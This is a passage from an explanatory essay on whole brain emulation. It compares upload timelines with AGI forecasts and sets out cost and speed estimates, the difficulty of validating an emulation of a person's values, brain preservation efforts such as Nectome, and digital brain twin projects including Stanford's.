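Forecasts for AGI also vary widely. In July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on the website Metaculus put the first general AI system at October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median of 2050 among experts who were asked to assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Its demanding definition required the AI to outperform all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

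The 2026 memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and sees essentially no overlap between those dates and the dates for emulation. That is true if AGI arrives in the 2030s, but not for every pair of forecasts. Schons's date for emulation, the late 2040s, is slightly before the experts' date for AGI, 2050. But someone who doubts that AI will advance quickly has little reason to accept the most hopeful date for brain emulation, so AGI is more likely to come first.

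The order matters because much of the interest in uploads is in what they could do before other AI could. The memo estimates that one upload would need 10,000 to 40,000 of the processors companies now use for AI, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at no more than about five times human speed. Hardly anyone would pay that much for work other AI could do for far less.

These figures would also change several earlier predictions. At 1,000 times human speed, Ruth's upload would wait 19 years between her daughter's Sunday calls, but at five times human speed it would wait five weeks. A team of uploads with a four-year lead over its rivals would gain 20 years of thinking about AI safety, not 4,000. A century of experience, long enough for an upload's values to drift far, would take 20 years and cost between $3.5 billion and $14 billion. Computing will presumably get cheaper, but the first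 uploads might be slow, rare and closely watched.

AI could also shorten the wait. The memo considers the work that would remain once AGI existed, assuming AGI would trace neurons and design experiments almost for free. Working out how neurons respond and change would take 3 to 12 months, partly because lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature. Testing the method on mice would take 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human another 2 to 4. These steps mostly have to be done in sequence, so the total is between 7 and 20 months if nothing goes badly wrong, though the memo's summary allows several years.

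By this reasoning, AGI in 2032 would make a human upload possible in the mid-2030s, about ninety years before the neuroscientists' median date. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the work that much, because it has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. Another reason for doubt, given in the memo, is that few people may want to pay for uploads once better AI exists. Even so, anyone who expects AGI soon can't be confident that uploads are a century away.

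### Why nobody could yet check the result

Without a full recording of Ruth's brain, engineers would have little to check the upload's activity against. They could compare its behaviour with hers, but they would have little evidence that it behaved that way for the same reasons.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has no standard tests for emulations. They want tests to cover not only how well an emulation predicts brain activity but also how it behaves in a body and responds to deliberate interference. Scientists also don't agree on which biological details an emulation must contain, so they can't check it against a list of parts.

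Researchers have begun to build tests for small animals. In one, they recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single young zebrafish for two hours while it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other sights. They trained a model on eight kinds of task and tested it on a ninth, where it predicted the next moment of activity better than activity further ahead. Training it first on recordings from two other fish didn't improve its predictions. One failed attempt proves little, but engineers would want to know why it failed before using other people's brains to fill the gaps in Ruth's.

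Fruit flies could provide a simple test of whether an emulation preserves individual character. Even genetically identical flies differ in whether they tend to turn left or right, and each fly keeps its preference for days. Researchers could record which way a hundred flies turned, emulate each one from a scan, and check whether emulations of the left-turning flies also turned left. A preference for turning left isn't a moral view, but if the emulations lost it, there would be little reason to expect an emulation of Ruth to keep her habit of reporting her mistakes.

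Checking a human upload would also take time, which better technology might not reduce. To find out whether its values stay stable over ten years of experience, someone would have to run it through all ten, which would take two calendar years at five times human speed. And if the test showed that the scan had missed an important molecule, the engineers couldn't scan the brain again, because the first scan would have destroyed it.

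### People who are already preserving their brains

People who expect to die before these problems are solved can arrange to have their brains preserved, in the hope that a later generation will revive them, perhaps as uploads. In 2018 the American start-up Nectome announced plans to offer this to people with terminal illnesses. The procedure would have killed them, because it involved pumping preserving chemicals through the brain while they were alive under anaesthetic. About 25 people paid a refundable $10,000 deposit to join the waiting list. Neuroscientists objected that nobody knew whether memories would survive, and MIT ended its research contract with the company.

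Nectome's method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, fixes the brain's structure with chemicals and then cools the brain for long-term storage. It preserves the connections between neurons, and researchers expect it to keep proteins and other large molecules in place. But it stops all electrical activity and destroys the differences in charge that neurons use to fire.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists what a preserved brain would retain. About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of these connections. But the median participant gave only a 41 per cent chance that someone could in theory recover even some long-term memories from a perfectly preserved brain. Answers clustered around 75 and 10 per cent, so participants were split between optimists and sceptics. Participants who knew more about memory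 were not significantly more or less hopeful.

Experiments on animals provide some support for the optimists. Worms that learned something before scientists froze them still acted on it after thawing. *Structural brain preservation* (2024) cites this among several findings as evidence that memory can survive a complete pause. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), which shares an author with the worm study, cautions that nobody else has repeated that study. It also describes the question of whether preserved structure would be enough to keep a person's memories or identity as unresolved.

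Neither the survey nor the worms provide much evidence about morals. The survey didn't distinguish memories of events from learned skills and habits, and Ruth's practice of staying with dying patients is more like a habit. Its questions also assumed ideal preservation, but in practice preservation is often delayed after death, and brain tissue deteriorates quickly without blood.

One of the survey's results bears on what people should do now. When participants imagined that scientists had only an animal's preserved brain and general knowledge of its species, their median estimate of the chance of emulating the brain was 40 per cent. The median rose to 62 per cent when scientists had also recorded the animal's brain cells while it was alive. Evidence of a person's moral views also has to be collected while they are alive. Someone who wants their upload to keep those views would do well to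 answer the same moral dilemmas twice and have the answers stored with their brain.

### Whether the subject deserves attention yet

The 2026 memo concludes that spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI arrives would probably not be worth it. Its author thinks the money would matter mainly if uploads could greatly reduce the danger from AI and a worldwide pause in AI development gave researchers time to make them, and considers both unlikely. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* goes further, because its author fears that partial emulations would speed up the development of dangerous AI.

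These are arguments against funding the technology, and they are much weaker as reasons against studying what a copy would have to preserve. Questionnaires, hidden tests of honesty and studies of brain injury cost little and don't bring uploads any closer. Some are already useful, because doctors and families also need to know how dementia or a new drug changes someone's character.

A stronger objection is that early work could answer the wrong questions. If uploads arrive only after AGI, the people who make them will have tools that nobody can now foresee, and will probably find today's proposals obsolete. But they won't be able to test people who are already dead. Collecting evidence from living people who have chosen preservation is therefore a much higher priority than writing rules for societies of uploads.

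### What a digital twin would copy

Companies and universities may start to offer copies of people's brains long before anyone can make an upload. A "digital twin" of a brain is a computer model that researchers adjust to match measurements from a living person. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes an international study in which researchers made twins of 6,986 people, some healthy and some with dementia. Each twin had only 90 connected regions, and the researchers tuned the activity of these regions until it resembled the person's brain scan. The twins may help explain how diseases change the brain, but they don't contain anyone's memories or opinions.

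More detailed twins would probably combine several kinds of measurement. Researchers led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick argue that a twin can only be as faithful as the measurements used to build it, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. They envisage microscope images of small samples, statistics about cells and wiring over larger areas, and an MRI scan of the individual. If engineers made a twin of Ruth this way, the MRI scan would be hers, but most of the fine detail would come from other people. An upload from a preserved brain would need far less gap-filling.

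On 2 November 2026 Stanford University announced a large project of this kind, the Stanford Digital Brain Project. Its scientists plan to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years and use them to train an AI model that serves as a digital twin of the human brain. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that private donors are paying for the project and that Stanford hasn't said how much. It also reports doubts about whether the project is feasible and how useful it would be.

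The project will use two techniques that work from outside the skull. Functional MRI measures changes in blood flow and oxygen, which follow the activity of neurons by several seconds. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects the magnetic fields that large groups of neurons produce. It is much faster but locates the activity less precisely. Neither can pick out single neurons. In the human sample that researchers mapped, a cubic millimetre of cortex contained about 16,000 neurons, and even a very good MRI scanner blurs thousands of them together.

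If the project succeeds, its model might predict how activity spreads through someone's brain when they see a face or hear a story. It would not contain that person's neurons, synapses or receptors, or any memory that didn't affect the recordings. In the 2025 report's terms, it would be a simulation, not an emulation. It would be closer to the language-model imitations of people than to an upload, although it would learn from brain activity instead of interviews. Training on 100 people could also teach it more about what their brains have in common than about what makes any one of them unusual.

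The recordings could still be useful for studying moral character. If the volunteers judged a set of moral dilemmas twice and also gave a two-hour interview, researchers could test whether 140 hours of brain recordings predicted a person's unusual verdicts better than the interview did. If they did, that would support the proposal to copy someone's values by training an AI on recordings of their brain. If they didn't, people's consciences might differ in details too fine for these scanners to detect.
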